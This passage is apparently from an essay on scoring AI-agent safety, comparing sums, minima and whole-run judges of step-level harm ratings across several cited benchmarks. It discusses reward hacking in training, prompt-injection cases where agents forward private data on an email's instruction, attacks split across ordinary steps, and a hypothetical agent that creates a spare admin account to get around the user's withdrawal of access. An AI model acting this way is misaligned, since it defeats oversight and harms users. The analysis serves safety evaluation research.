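Ding offers three ways to combine the step scores on each criterion: the minimum, the weighted mean and the geometric mean. The minimum is for safety-critical tasks, where any failed step disqualifies the run. The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, is meant to reward balanced performance across steps. The next table compares the three on a scale where 5 is best, with every step weighted equally.

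| Method | 5-5-5-1 | Nineteen 5s and one 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| Geometric mean | 3.34 | 4.61 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |

The bad step lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean, but its effect on both shrinks as the run gets longer, and only the minimum is unaffected by length.

However, Ding then takes a weighted average across the criteria, so high scores on some can again mask a low score on another. If the minimum is 1 for safety and 5 for each of four other criteria, equal weights give the run a score of 4.2. In Ding's similar example, scores of 5 for search, 5 for extraction and 1 for reasoning average 3.8 and pass a threshold of 3.5. The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each criterion.

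On a scale that stops at 5, a single threshold on the overall score can exclude every run that scores below 3 on reasoning, so Ding isn't quite right that no such threshold could do the same job as separate ones. Reasoning has a weight of 0.3 in the example, so these runs must average below 4.4. But a threshold of 4.4 would also reject a run that scored 4 on everything, so separate thresholds are still better. Ding's main experiments test both means and the separate thresholds but not the minimum, so they provide no evidence for using the minimum on safety-critical tasks.

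### Rare and severe failures

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's reliability along four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall score averages the first three and leaves safety out, because they consider safety violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look good in an average. If safety were one of four equally weighted dimensions, a fall in its score from 1 to 0.99 would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. They concede that leaving safety out makes the overall score an incomplete picture of reliability, and they plan to look for a principled way to include it.

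Within a run, they let the worst violation decide. A language model rates each error, and the run gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether its worst violation is low, medium or high in severity. The reason they give is that a run with many minor errors shouldn't outweigh a run with one severe error. The safety score for a set of runs is then

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average weight of those runs).

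This formula averages over runs, so it can still hide a severe violation. Suppose one agent has 99 clean runs and one with a high-severity violation, and another has 96 clean runs and four with low-severity violations. The first scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 and the second scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, and those figures differ between the two agents.

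The argument about tail risk concerns averages over runs, and it doesn't settle how to combine the steps within one run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* starts from the same concern, that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous cost can give a small average, but its method adds up the step costs within each run. Across runs, it then ignores totals below a cutoff and gives the highest totals the most weight.

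A simple way to give rare disasters more weight is to average only the worst 1% of runs. If 999 runs have a total harm of 0 and one has a total of 500, the mean over all the runs is 0.5, but the mean over the worst ten is 50. An evaluator can therefore take rare disasters seriously and still add up the step ratings within each run. Evaluators need to score each run by its worst step only if they think that lesser harms never add up to a severe one.

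### Summed rewards in training

Another argument comes from training experiments in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). Language models were trained to solve maths problems with the help of a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a written solution. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so the range of possible values grows with the number of steps. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the sum can reach 5 for a 5-step solution and 50 for a 50-step solution, while the minimum reward stays between 0 and 1 at any length.

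Suppose a solution begins with three planning steps, each with a reward of 0.9, followed by a wrong calculation with a reward of −0.5.

| | Planning | Planning | Planning | Wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Sum from this step on | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Minimum from this step on | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Training roughly makes steps with high values more likely and those with low values less likely. Under the sum, the model learns to plan more and calculate less, even though the solution is wrong. Under the minimum, all four steps become less likely. Cheng and colleagues saw the first pattern in practice and called it "only thinking, not solving". In one of their examples, the model lists trigonometric identities that might help but never puts in the numbers.

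They trained the process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked whether each step of a solution was correct. They then used it to train three models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 problems, and tested those models on five sets of competition-level problems. The next table shows the average accuracy of one of the three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
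|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step rewards | about 30% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step rewards | 49.3% |
| Minimum of step rewards, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With summed rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by the 80th the model was performing well below its starting level. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum step reward, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. On one of the test sets, it matched the accuracy of training on final answers with about 30% as many updates.

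These results don't show that a strict minimum is best. Cheng and colleagues used a soft version, which gives most of the weight to the lowest reward but some to the others. When they moved closer to a strict minimum in a smaller comparison on another model, average accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.8%.

Using the minimum did not permanently stop the model from exploiting its rewards, either. After about 270 updates with step rewards alone, the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you." The process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow, and it did not penalize these replies. A model can raise a solution's minimum score by leaving out every step that might go wrong, even though it can't do so by adding good steps.

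*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for deciding which steps deserve credit for a result, gives the same reason for preferring the minimum, that high-scoring steps can't hide errors. But these scores reward good reasoning rather than rate harm. If harm ratings start at 0, no step can earn credit, so an agent can't improve its total by adding steps. The exploit works on harm ratings only if helpful steps receive negative ratings or the evaluator uses the mean. The experiments are a good reason not to let good steps offset bad ones, but they don't show that harms shouldn't be added up.

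### One leak and a hundred leaks

The main objection to the worst-step rule is that it ignores repetition. Suppose one agent exposes one customer's records and another exposes the records of a hundred customers, one at a time. If every exposure is rated 8, the maximum is 8 in both cases. The scoring used by Rabanser and colleagues also ignores repetition. They instruct the judge to rate exposure of personal data between 6 and 8 out of 10, which converts to a weight of 0.5 whether a run contains one exposure or a hundred.

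This may not matter for a release decision if one exposure is already enough to fail the agent. It matters a lot when a developer compares two versions, because an update that cuts the exposures from a hundred to one shows no improvement. It would also matter in training. In the strict form of the rule that Cheng and colleagues propose, every step after the worst one has a value of zero, so training would not discourage further harm after that step.

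Someone can accept this objection and still believe that lesser harms never add up to a severe one, because that belief doesn't cover repeats of the same harm. The rule then needs repair. The next table compares three repairs, and its last column shows whether each still treats one severe step as worse than several mild ones.

| Rule | One 8 | A hundred 8s | Worse run: 8-0-0 or 3-3-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
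| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8-0-0 |
| Count by severity class | 1 severe | 100 severe | 8-0-0 |
| Mean of the three worst steps | 2.67 | 8 | 3-3-3 |
| Maximum, with the sum to break ties | 8, then 8 | 8, then 800 | 8-0-0 |

Counting violations by severity class has precedents. Rabanser and colleagues report the average number of violations at each severity level for their customer-service tests, alongside the worst-violation score. They also point to aviation, where regulators class hazards from minor to catastrophic and set a separate target for each class. The target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, and a good record on minor faults doesn't relax it. An evaluator can rank two runs this way by comparing the number of severe violations first, then the lower classes only if those are equal.

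This method is weakest at the boundaries between classes. Rabanser and colleagues class an error rated 5.5 as low and anything just above it as medium. If a higher class always outweighs a lower one, one error rated 5.6 counts as worse than any number of errors rated 5.5.

Averaging the few worst steps works less well. If the average covers three steps, the score stops rising after the third exposure, so three exposures and a hundred both score 8. A run with one severe step can also score below a run with three less severe ones, since 8-0-0 averages 2.67 and 3-3-3 averages 3. Averaging the worst 5% of steps instead of a fixed number makes the score depend on length again. A 20-step run with one 8 and nineteen 0s scores 8, but after 20 more harmless steps the worst 5% is two steps and the score falls to 4.

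The default rule in Opoku and Banahene, which treats each score as a chance of failure, is another possible compromise. One step with a score of 0.6 gives the run 0.6, two give 0.84 and five give 0.99, so each repeated step raises the run's score, but by less than the one before. But ten steps with a score of 0.1 give 0.65, which is worse than the single step at 0.6. As Opoku and Banahene note, a high run score can come from one severe step or from several moderate ones. An evaluator who thinks severe harms are different in kind needs to know which of these produced the score.

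Using the sum to break ties handles both columns of the table correctly, but it has a less obvious flaw. A stretch rated 5 ranks as worse than a stretch rated 3-3 because its worst step is rated higher. If a step rated 8 comes before each stretch, the worst steps tie and the sums decide, so 8-3-3, with a sum of 14, ranks as worse than 8-5, with a sum of 13. Adding the same earlier step to both has reversed the ranking, which violates separability more seriously than the plain maximum does.

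We can avoid the reversal by comparing the runs' worst steps first, then breaking ties with their second-worst steps, and so on. If both runs start with a step rated 8, their second-worst steps are rated 5 and 3, so the run with the 5 is still worse. A run with a hundred exposures is also worse than a run with one, because their second-worst steps are rated 8 and 0.

If ratings are whole numbers and no run has more than 100 steps, the repaired worst-step rule ranks runs the same way as a sum of weights in which each point on the scale counts 101 times as much as the point below it. The function v, which converts ratings into weights, is therefore very steep. One exposure rated 8 is worse than a hundred rated 7, and one mistaken rating can decide the verdict, which becomes more likely as runs get longer. Such steep weights are hard to defend if 7 and 8 are degrees of the same harm, but they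 make more sense if the levels stand for different kinds of harm, such as a misfiled document and a deleted database.

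## The case for judging the run as a whole

Adding the ratings and taking the worst one both rely on the assumption that a harmful run will have at least one step whose rating shows the harm. People who prefer a global judgement disagree, because they think harm can come from the way steps combine, so a run can be harmful even if every step looks harmless alone.

### Two harmless steps

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a private file of customers' contact details and to post text on the company's public help page. In one run it reads the file and then posts the help desk's phone number, and in another it reads the file and then posts a customer's. In both runs, a rater who looks at each step in isolation sees a permitted file access and a phone number on a help page.

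| | First step | Second step | Isolated ratings | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Reads the file | Posts the help desk's number | 0-0 | 0 |
| Run B | Reads the file | Posts a number from the file | 0-0 | 8 |

An aggregation rule is a function of the ratings, so it must give both runs the same score, F(0, 0), however it weights the steps. The sum, the maximum and the peak-end average all give 0, and so does Opoku and Banahene's rule, because 1 − (1 × 1) = 0.

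Stricter ratings don't help either. A cautious rater might give a 3 to any access to private data and a 3 to any public post. Both runs are then rated 3-3, so any pass mark that fails run B also fails run A. Adding up these stricter ratings also makes an agent that reads three private files and posts nothing look riskier than the leak, with a score of 9 against 6.

The argument applies only to ratings of steps seen in isolation, because a rater who knew where the number came from could give the second step of run B an 8.

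Harm can also come from a step the agent never takes. *AgentDoG2* lists unfinished duties, such as failing to revoke temporary access, among the risks of long runs. Suppose an agent gives a contractor access to a server, checks the contractor's work and reports that the job is done. All three steps are fine, but the agent never revokes the access, and a missing step gets no rating. Under the paper's definition, an unsafe run must contain an unsafe step, so a rater has to attribute the omission to one of the three, presumably the final report. But nothing in the report shows that the contractor still has access.

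### How well whole-run judges do

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges finished runs in two stages. One language model, the Compressor, condenses the whole record into 16 vectors (lists of numbers). A second model, the Reader, estimates the probability that the run is unsafe from these vectors and the full record, since the vectors can't hold every detail. The system learns from labels for whole runs, so nobody has to rate individual steps.

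The experiments compared TRACE with several alternatives, including a model fine-tuned on the same run labels and MAGE, a system that follows a run step by step and keeps a short memory of anything relevant to safety. ASSEBench contains 2,293 agent records, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Pre-Ex-Bench consists of synthetic plans for the judge to check before the agent acts. R-Judge has 569 short records, averaging two or three turns. The table shows accuracy with one of the four base models, Qwen3-8B.

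| Test set | Fine-tuned model | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | 80.2% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | 90.5% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| R-Judge | 92.4% | 92.6% | 93.4% |

TRACE had the highest accuracy with all four base models on all three sets, beating the strongest alternative by up to 12.6 percentage points. But none of the alternatives rates steps in isolation and then combines the ratings. The results therefore show that some ways of reading a run are better than others, but they don't show that reading a run is better than combining ratings of its steps.

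A smaller test addresses the combination argument more directly. Hong and colleagues took 500 cases from LongSafety, a collection of texts averaging about 5,400 words, and sorted them by where the evidence of danger lies. In one group, each passage is safe alone, but two or more are dangerous together, such as exaggerated claims about a product and a plan to advertise it to consumers. A perfect rater of isolated passages would mark every passage in this group as safe, so no rule for combining its ratings could identify the unsafe cases. TRACE found 60.6% of them, compared with 34.8% for the fine-tuned model and 33.2% for MAGE. These passages are paragraphs of text, so the result may not carry over to tool calls.

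TRACE also missed some combinations in records of agents at work. In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project, and the agent followed an instruction in the email to find the user's next flight and send the details to someone else. Searching for a booking and sending an email are both routine, and TRACE rated the run safe. It made the same mistake with an agent that searched for patients with Huntington's disease and emailed the list to a doctor without checking that the doctor was entitled to see it. Reading the whole run also doesn't guarantee that a judge will detect a single dangerous step. TRACE passed a run in which an agent raised the speed of an assembly line from 5 to 8 without a safety check.

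A whole-run judge can also reach the right verdict without knowing what went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 runs, which average 24 steps each and include 978 risky steps in total. Nobody attacks the agent in these runs, so any harm comes from its own errors, such as sending private notes to the wrong person after skipping a check. The next table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 13 general models at detecting risky runs, with people trained in the same guidelines as the annotators. The results are for the 536 synthetic runs and are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a judge finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms.

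| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the run is risky | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps, to within three steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name the kind of error (5 kinds) | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and name the exact error (12 kinds) | 36.1 | 73.2 |

Finding the risky step among 24 is harder than saying whether the run is risky, but people did almost as well at it. The model's performance dropped much more, which gives evaluators a practical reason to ask it about the whole run. A sum of its step labels would depend on the task it does worse. The worst-step rule would be less affected, because a judge who flags the wrong step of a risky run still gets the verdict right.

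Wang and colleagues made the synthetic risky runs by inserting one to three errors into safe ones, so every one of these runs contains faulty steps. The gap therefore doesn't show that the harm lies outside the steps. A developer who wants to fix the agent also needs to know which steps are faulty.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels only whole runs, 503 of them safe and 497 unsafe. Some of the unsafe runs have a delayed trigger, where an early action looks harmless but becomes dangerous several turns later. A rater who labelled that action without knowing what came later would miss the danger. GPT-5.4 did best at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, with an F1 score of 76.7, but it identified the source of the risk in only 33.6% of the unsafe runs and the way the agent failed in 13.5%. The labels may partly explain the last figure, since human annotators agreed on the type of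 failure only 67.3% of the time.

ATBench-Pro, the set of long runs in *AgentDoG2*, includes attacks that split a malicious goal across ordinary-looking steps. *AgentDoG2* concludes that for these runs "inspecting isolated actions is insufficient". It tests many of the same models both on single proposed steps, with the earlier steps in view, and on whole runs. The first column below averages F1 scores for unsafe steps over three step-level test sets, and the second gives the F1 score for unsafe runs in ATBench-Pro.

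| Judge | Single steps | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard-4B (trained on steps) | 83.3 | 60.1 |
| StepSafe-4B (trained on steps) | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 85.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 61.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.8 | 79.2 |

The two columns use different data, so the ranking of judges within each column is more informative than the difference in scores between columns. StepGuard-4B is far ahead of GPT-6.1-Sol on steps but behind it on runs. Two guards that filter chat messages, LlamaGuard3-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B, score 0 on runs, yet they still get about 60% of the verdicts right because about 60% of the runs are safe.

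A judge that spots unsafe steps well can therefore still be poor at spotting unsafe runs. But these figures don't test StepGuard-4B on judging every step of the ATBench-Pro runs and combining the results. It might do much better that way than when it reads 49 tool calls at once. By the paper's definition, every unsafe run in the set contains an unsafe step, so a good enough step judge with the worst-step rule could in principle get every verdict right, as long as it had the rest of the run as context.

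### What only later steps reveal

A similar objection to adding up moment-by-moment ratings comes from the philosophy of well-being. In *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, Alexandrova (2005) disputes the assumption that ratings made at the time contain all the relevant information. She argues that some of it becomes available only in retrospect.

One of her examples comes from the philosopher L. W. Sumner. A woman is happy with a partner who is secretly using her for his own ends. When she finds out, she may decide that this was not a happy period of her life after all. Her earlier ratings left out the deception because she didn't know about it, not because she was careless.

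Kahneman could reply that the distress of finding out will lower the woman's later ratings, and so the total. Alexandrova doesn't think this is enough, because the woman's new judgement is about the earlier period, and the ratings for that period stay the same. The woman may also decide that the period was happy despite what she found out. Alexandrova argues that a measure of how people see their own lives should let them make that decision, and a sum of momentary ratings doesn't.

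Later steps can change the meaning of an agent's earlier steps too. Suppose an agent creates a second administrator account at step 5 and describes it as a backup for maintenance, and the rater gives the step a 0. At step 40, after the user has withdrawn the agent's access, the agent logs in through the second account. Step 5 now looks like preparation for getting around the user's control. The rater could not have known this at step 5, even after reading everything the agent had done by then.

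Adding up the harm from each step is enough if the evaluator wants to measure damage, since the account did no damage until the agent used it at step 40, which will get a high rating. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent was planning to escape control also needs to consider step 5, which is some of the best evidence in the run.

Part of Alexandrova's argument doesn't transfer to agents, because she gives the final word to the person whose life it is, and nobody has that authority over an agent's run. Her point about missing information doesn't depend on this authority, and tests of whole-run judges give it some support. Hong and colleagues compared cases where a few unsafe passages sit in a long harmless text with cases where an early clue matters only because of something at least four turns later. MAGE, which selects what to store as it goes along, scored 61.3% accuracy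 on the first kind and 51.8% on the second. TRACE, which reads everything before judging, scored 70.1% and 71.2%.

Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe run off just after its first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for detecting risk fell from 80.3 to 64.4, and no other model did noticeably better. The loss of hindsight probably explains only part of this drop. Risky runs contain more than two risky steps on average, so the cut also removed later errors that the judge might have caught. The shortened test also had a different mix of safe and unsafe cases.

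An evaluator with the finished record could change the rating of step 5. Alexandrova suggests something like this for people, where an interviewer would show them the record of their momentary ratings and invite them to revise it. The revised ratings might then add up to a sensible total. But an evaluator who revises ratings this way has already judged the run as a whole and is dividing that judgement among the steps.

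Alexandrova accepts adding up moments to judge a painful medical procedure if the only thing that matters is how it feels, but not for the courts, where fairness may matter more. The agent run most like the medical procedure is one whose harm consists of separate losses, such as several wrongly deleted files. Alexandrova also accepts that memory distorts people's overall judgements, but thinks psychologists should look for ways to reduce the distortion before giving up on such judgements.

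### Which conditions can a global judgement break?

Let G be the score a judge gives after considering the whole run. In the phone-number example, reading the file alone and posting a number alone each score 0, but reading the file and posting a number from it scores 8. G is therefore not additive, because 0 + 0 is not 8. It is also not separable, because posting a number is no worse than doing nothing if the agent hasn't opened the file but can be much worse if it has.

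The order of the actions also matters. If the agent posts a number before opening the file, the number can't have come from the file, so G is 0. The same two kinds of action, each rated 0 in isolation, therefore score 8 in one order and 0 in the other, which violates non-discrimination.

Defenders of global judgement think all these violations are correct. Kahneman and colleagues could agree, because they defend separability for ratings but not for events.

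Monotonicity in extension, the condition that adding a harmful step never improves the score, is harder to give up. Whether a defender can give it up depends on what counts as a harmful step. Suppose an agent publishes a customer file, which is rated 8, and then deletes the public page without asking anyone. A rater who sees only the deletion might give it a 4. But the deletion limits the leak, so a judge who sees the whole run is right to lower its score from 8 to 6. A good judge will therefore sometimes violate the condition if "harmful" means harmful in isolation.

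This defence doesn't work for the run rated 2-5-8-4. After emailing the customer records, the agent writes a misleading status note, which repairs nothing and so gives a judge no reason to score the run as better than 2-5-8.

The judge might find the note so clumsy that the leak now looks like incompetence rather than malice, which could justify a milder verdict on the agent. But if the agent was merely incompetent, it was just as incompetent in the run that stopped after the email. The note is therefore a reason to lower the scores of both runs, and the longer one still contains an extra harm. If two runs are judged on the same information, a step that does more damage and repairs none can't make the longer run less harmful.

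Defenders can accept this without giving up the combination argument. A judge could score each run by the harm that remains at the end, including harm that only a combination of steps produced. In the phone-number example this gives scores of 0, 0 and 8, which are not additive, but a step that only adds harm never improves the score.

The condition is easier to reject when applied to a human life. Alexandrova describes a mountaineer who looks back on a gruelling expedition and decides that it was as good as life gets, regardless of how each moment would have been rated. Another hard day might have made the expedition even better, because hardship can be part of what makes an achievement worthwhile. A second leak of customer data would not improve an agent's run in this way.

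## What the number on a step measures

People who disagree about how to combine ratings sometimes have different kinds of rating in mind. Suppose an agent tries to email customer records to an outside address and a filter blocks the message. The step did no harm, so its severity grade should be low. But the chance of harm just before the filter acted may have been 30%. The attempt is also about as strong evidence that the agent ignores its instructions as a successful leak would have been. These three ratings of the same step each combine differently over a run.

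### Severity grades

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades what agents do on a scale of seven levels.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | Reversible harm to the current user only |
| L3 | Irreversible harm to the current user only |
| L4 | The effect reached another party, an outside address or shared data |
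| L5 | The action expanded someone's privileges, for example by giving an outsider access to a file |
| L6 | A chain of completed harmful actions, each worse than the last |

The levels have a clear order, but their definitions don't set the distances between them. Adding the level numbers would make one reversible harm (2) and one irreversible harm (3) together exactly as bad as giving an outsider access to a file (5). Owiredu-Ashley instead gives a run the highest level that any of its steps reached, or L6 if the harmful actions escalated.

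On an ordinal scale like this one, any other numbers in the same order would carry the same information, so the choice of conversion that Theorem 1 leaves open is arbitrary. Runs graded 3-3-3 and 7-0-0 have sums of 9 and 7, but squaring every grade changes the sums to 27 and 49, which reverses the ranking. The worst-step rule ranks 7-0-0 as worse in both cases.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that people should use only statistics whose conclusions stay the same when one legitimate scale replaces another. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains this principle with inches and centimetres. The greater of two total lengths is the same in either unit, but the run with the greater total under one legitimate set of severity grades may not have the greater total under another.

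Owiredu-Ashley's data contain a case where this matters. GPT-4o mini did office tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. Fifty runs used a defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text, and 50 did not.

| | L0 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Spotlighting | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

If the levels keep their original numbers, spotlighting lowers the average from 2.76 to 2.50. If L1 counts as 1 and each higher level counts twice as much as the one below it, the averages with and without spotlighting are exactly equal, at 5.76. If each level counts three times as much as the one below, spotlighting raises the average from 21.8 to 25.0. Three runs at the top two levels are too few to show that the defence backfires, but a larger experiment wouldn't remove the problem, because someone would still have to choose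 the spacing between levels.

Evaluators mostly check their severity scales for whether they put dangers in the right order. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for robots and other embodied agents, two language models scored each danger from 1 to 10, and the average was converted to a grade of low, moderate, high or severe, with cut-offs at 1, 4, 7 and 8.5. The models ranked the dangers almost identically (a correlation of 0.94), and people who compared 30 pairs agreed with the grades in 93.3% of them. But the lower two grades each cover three points, while the upper two each cover one and a half. Adding grades numbered 1 to 4 therefore uses a different spacing from adding the original scores, and checking the order can't show which spacing is right.

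A judge can also rank answers in the right order but rate them far too high or too low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 language-model judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. On a nine-point scale, 7 or more meant that the answer was usable without edits. All 33 set-ups ranked pairs of answers better than chance, but their estimates of the share that was usable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. When someone adds up step ratings, this kind of error grows with the number of steps. A judge that rates every step half a point too high adds 10 points to the total for a 20-step run and 100 points for a 200-step run.

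Agreement among raters doesn't show what their ratings measure either. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer questions about how hateful social media comments were. They fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that uses the pattern of answers to estimate how hateful a comment must be to move a rater from one answer to the next. These thresholds should rise from the mildest answer to the most severe. The thresholds for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order, although the models agreed well with each other on most questions.

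Psychologists have added up ordinal ratings for decades. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke looked at every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales ("strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"), and found that all those that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers. They show that this can produce effects that don't exist and hide ones that do, and that the analysis itself offers no reliable way to notice these errors. More data won't help, according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), because the mistake is in the statistical model. The paper recommends estimating the distances between scores instead of assuming that they are equal.

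In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) prefer to treat the severity of AI harms as ordinal. They argue that numerical scores are often arbitrary and that even curators of the same incident database rate the same incident differently. For comparison, they use an existing index that averages the ranks of the harms. This arguably reintroduces the assumption of equal spacing, because an average of ranks treats every gap between neighbouring ranks as the same size.

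### What would justify equal spacing

Narens and Luce (1986) describe the classical condition for adding measurements. There must be a way to join two things, and the number for the joined thing must equal the sum of the numbers for its parts. Length meets this condition because anyone can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. The only arbitrary choice is the unit.

Two harms are joined when both happen in the same run. If the grades are amounts of harm, two steps graded 2 should be as bad as one step graded 4, and a 2 and a 3 together should be as bad as a 5. An evaluator can test this by asking the people who would bear the harm to make such comparisons, or by checking the comparisons against a quantity that can be added, such as hours of repair work.

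The answers might show that the grades need converting. If people find three steps rated 3 exactly as bad as one step rated 7, a 7 should weigh three times as much as a 3. Kahneman and colleagues rely on this possibility in their first theorem, which derives weights that are fixed except for their unit from ratings that have only an order and a zero. Their cardinality axiom lets someone skip the conversion. Comparing single steps in pairs can't do as much, because it leaves both the zero and the unit open, as Lyu and Thompson point out.

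People's answers might also contradict each other. Suppose they judge two steps graded 3 to be as bad as one step graded 5, and two steps graded 5 to be as bad as one graded 7. If the weights are added, four steps graded 3 must then be as bad as one graded 7. If people find the four mild steps much less bad than that, no conversion from grades to weights will make the sum match their answers, and the evaluator can use only the worst grade and the number of steps at each grade.

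### Probabilities of harm

Probabilities have a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so spacing isn't a problem, but they don't simply add either. Let hₜ be the hazard at step t, meaning the probability that harm first occurs at this step, given that none has occurred before. A run gets through the first step without harm with probability 1 − h₁. Of the runs that do, a share 1 − h₂ also get through the second, and so on. Multiplying these shares gives the chance of no harm at all, so

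chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Define the cumulative hazard as

H = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − … − ln(1 − hₙ).

The chance of at least one harm is then 1 − e^(−H). When one stretch of steps follows another, their cumulative hazards add exactly, unlike their chances of harm. For example, two 100-step stretches with a hazard of 1% per step each have a 63.4% chance of harm, and adding those chances gives an impossible 126.8%. Each stretch has a cumulative hazard of 1.005, so the total is 2.010 and the chance of harm over both is 86.6%.

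For harm to occur first at step t, the run must reach step t without causing harm and then cause harm at that step. The chance of both is at most hₜ, so the chance of harm anywhere in the run is at most the sum of the hazards, h₁ + … + hₙ.

| 200 steps with a hazard of | Plain sum | Cumulative hazard | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% each | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.181 |
| 1% each | 2.0 | 2.010 | 0.866 |

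At a hazard of 0.1% per step, the plain sum is close enough to the run's chance of harm for most purposes. At 1% per step, the sum exceeds 1 after 100 steps, so it is no longer a probability. Even sums below 1 can put runs in the wrong order. Six steps with a hazard of 10% each have a higher sum (0.6) than one step with a hazard of 50% (0.5), but a lower chance of harm (46.9% compared with 50%).

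### Why the history matters

The product formula has the same form as the default rule in Opoku and Banahene, whose result is the chance of a failure only if the steps are independent. With hazards, the formula doesn't require independence, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. The formula gives the wrong result when someone uses probabilities that don't account for the earlier steps.

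Suppose an agent deletes ten files from a folder that it believes is temporary, and there is a 10% chance that the belief is wrong, in which case every deletion does harm. Each deletion considered alone has a 10% chance of being harmful. Treating the ten as independent gives a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one does harm, but the true chance is 10%. The hazard is 10% at the first deletion and zero after that, because a harmless first deletion shows that the folder was temporary.

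Ignoring the history can also make a run look safer than it is. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. Its first step, searching the customer database, is reasonable, and a check of each action alone would probably approve every step up to the leak. *SafetyDrift* instead tracks what data the agent has seen, what capabilities it has used and whether its actions can be undone, and uses that state to calculate the chance of an eventual violation.

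*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the same request can vary in risk. In one experiment, a user sets a safety rule, such as that the agent must ask before deleting any email, and returns to the task after a long, harmless conversation. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of cases when the new request repeated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only in the earlier conversation.

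Shen and colleagues also prove that if the hazard is at least ε at every opportunity for harm, whatever has happened before, the chance of harm over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This holds however the steps depend on each other. If the hazard stays above zero but keeps shrinking, the chance of harm may not approach certainty. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never exceeds one half, however long the agent works. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it does approach certainty, because their sum grows without limit.

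Hazards that depend on the history describe one particular run. To get the rate for an agent in general, a developer has to apply the formula to each course a run can take and then average the results. If half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 2% per step and the other half have none, the average hazard at the start is 1%. Putting 1% into the formula for 200 steps gives 86.6%, but the correct figure is 49.1%, because half the runs have no hazard at any step.

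### Estimating hazards when runs can end in several ways

An evaluator estimates the hazard at step 40 by taking all the runs that reached step 40 without harm and finding the share that did harm at that step. Medical researchers use the same method, called survival analysis, on patients. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that can claim a reward at once or keep deferring it. A run that reaches the time limit without a claim still counts at every step up to the limit. Statisticians call such a run censored because nobody knows what would have happened next.

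Harm isn't the only thing that ends a run. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, lets each attempt end the run in one of three ways: the agent completes the task as approved (with probability s), stops safely (g), or escapes its limits (e), which means that an action has an effect outside what the operator allowed. Otherwise it tries again, until it has used up K attempts. The chance of an escape at attempt t is eₜ multiplied by the chance that the run is still going, so

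chance of escape within K attempts = Σ eₜ(1 − h₁)…(1 − hₜ₋₁),

where Σ adds over the attempts from 1 to K and h = s + g + e is the chance that an attempt ends the run in any way. The next table uses Bouke's example, in which the agent never stops safely, and adds the result of using the simpler product formula on the escapes alone.

| Chance of escape and of completion, per attempt | Chance of escape within 10 attempts | Product formula on escapes alone |
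|---|---|---|
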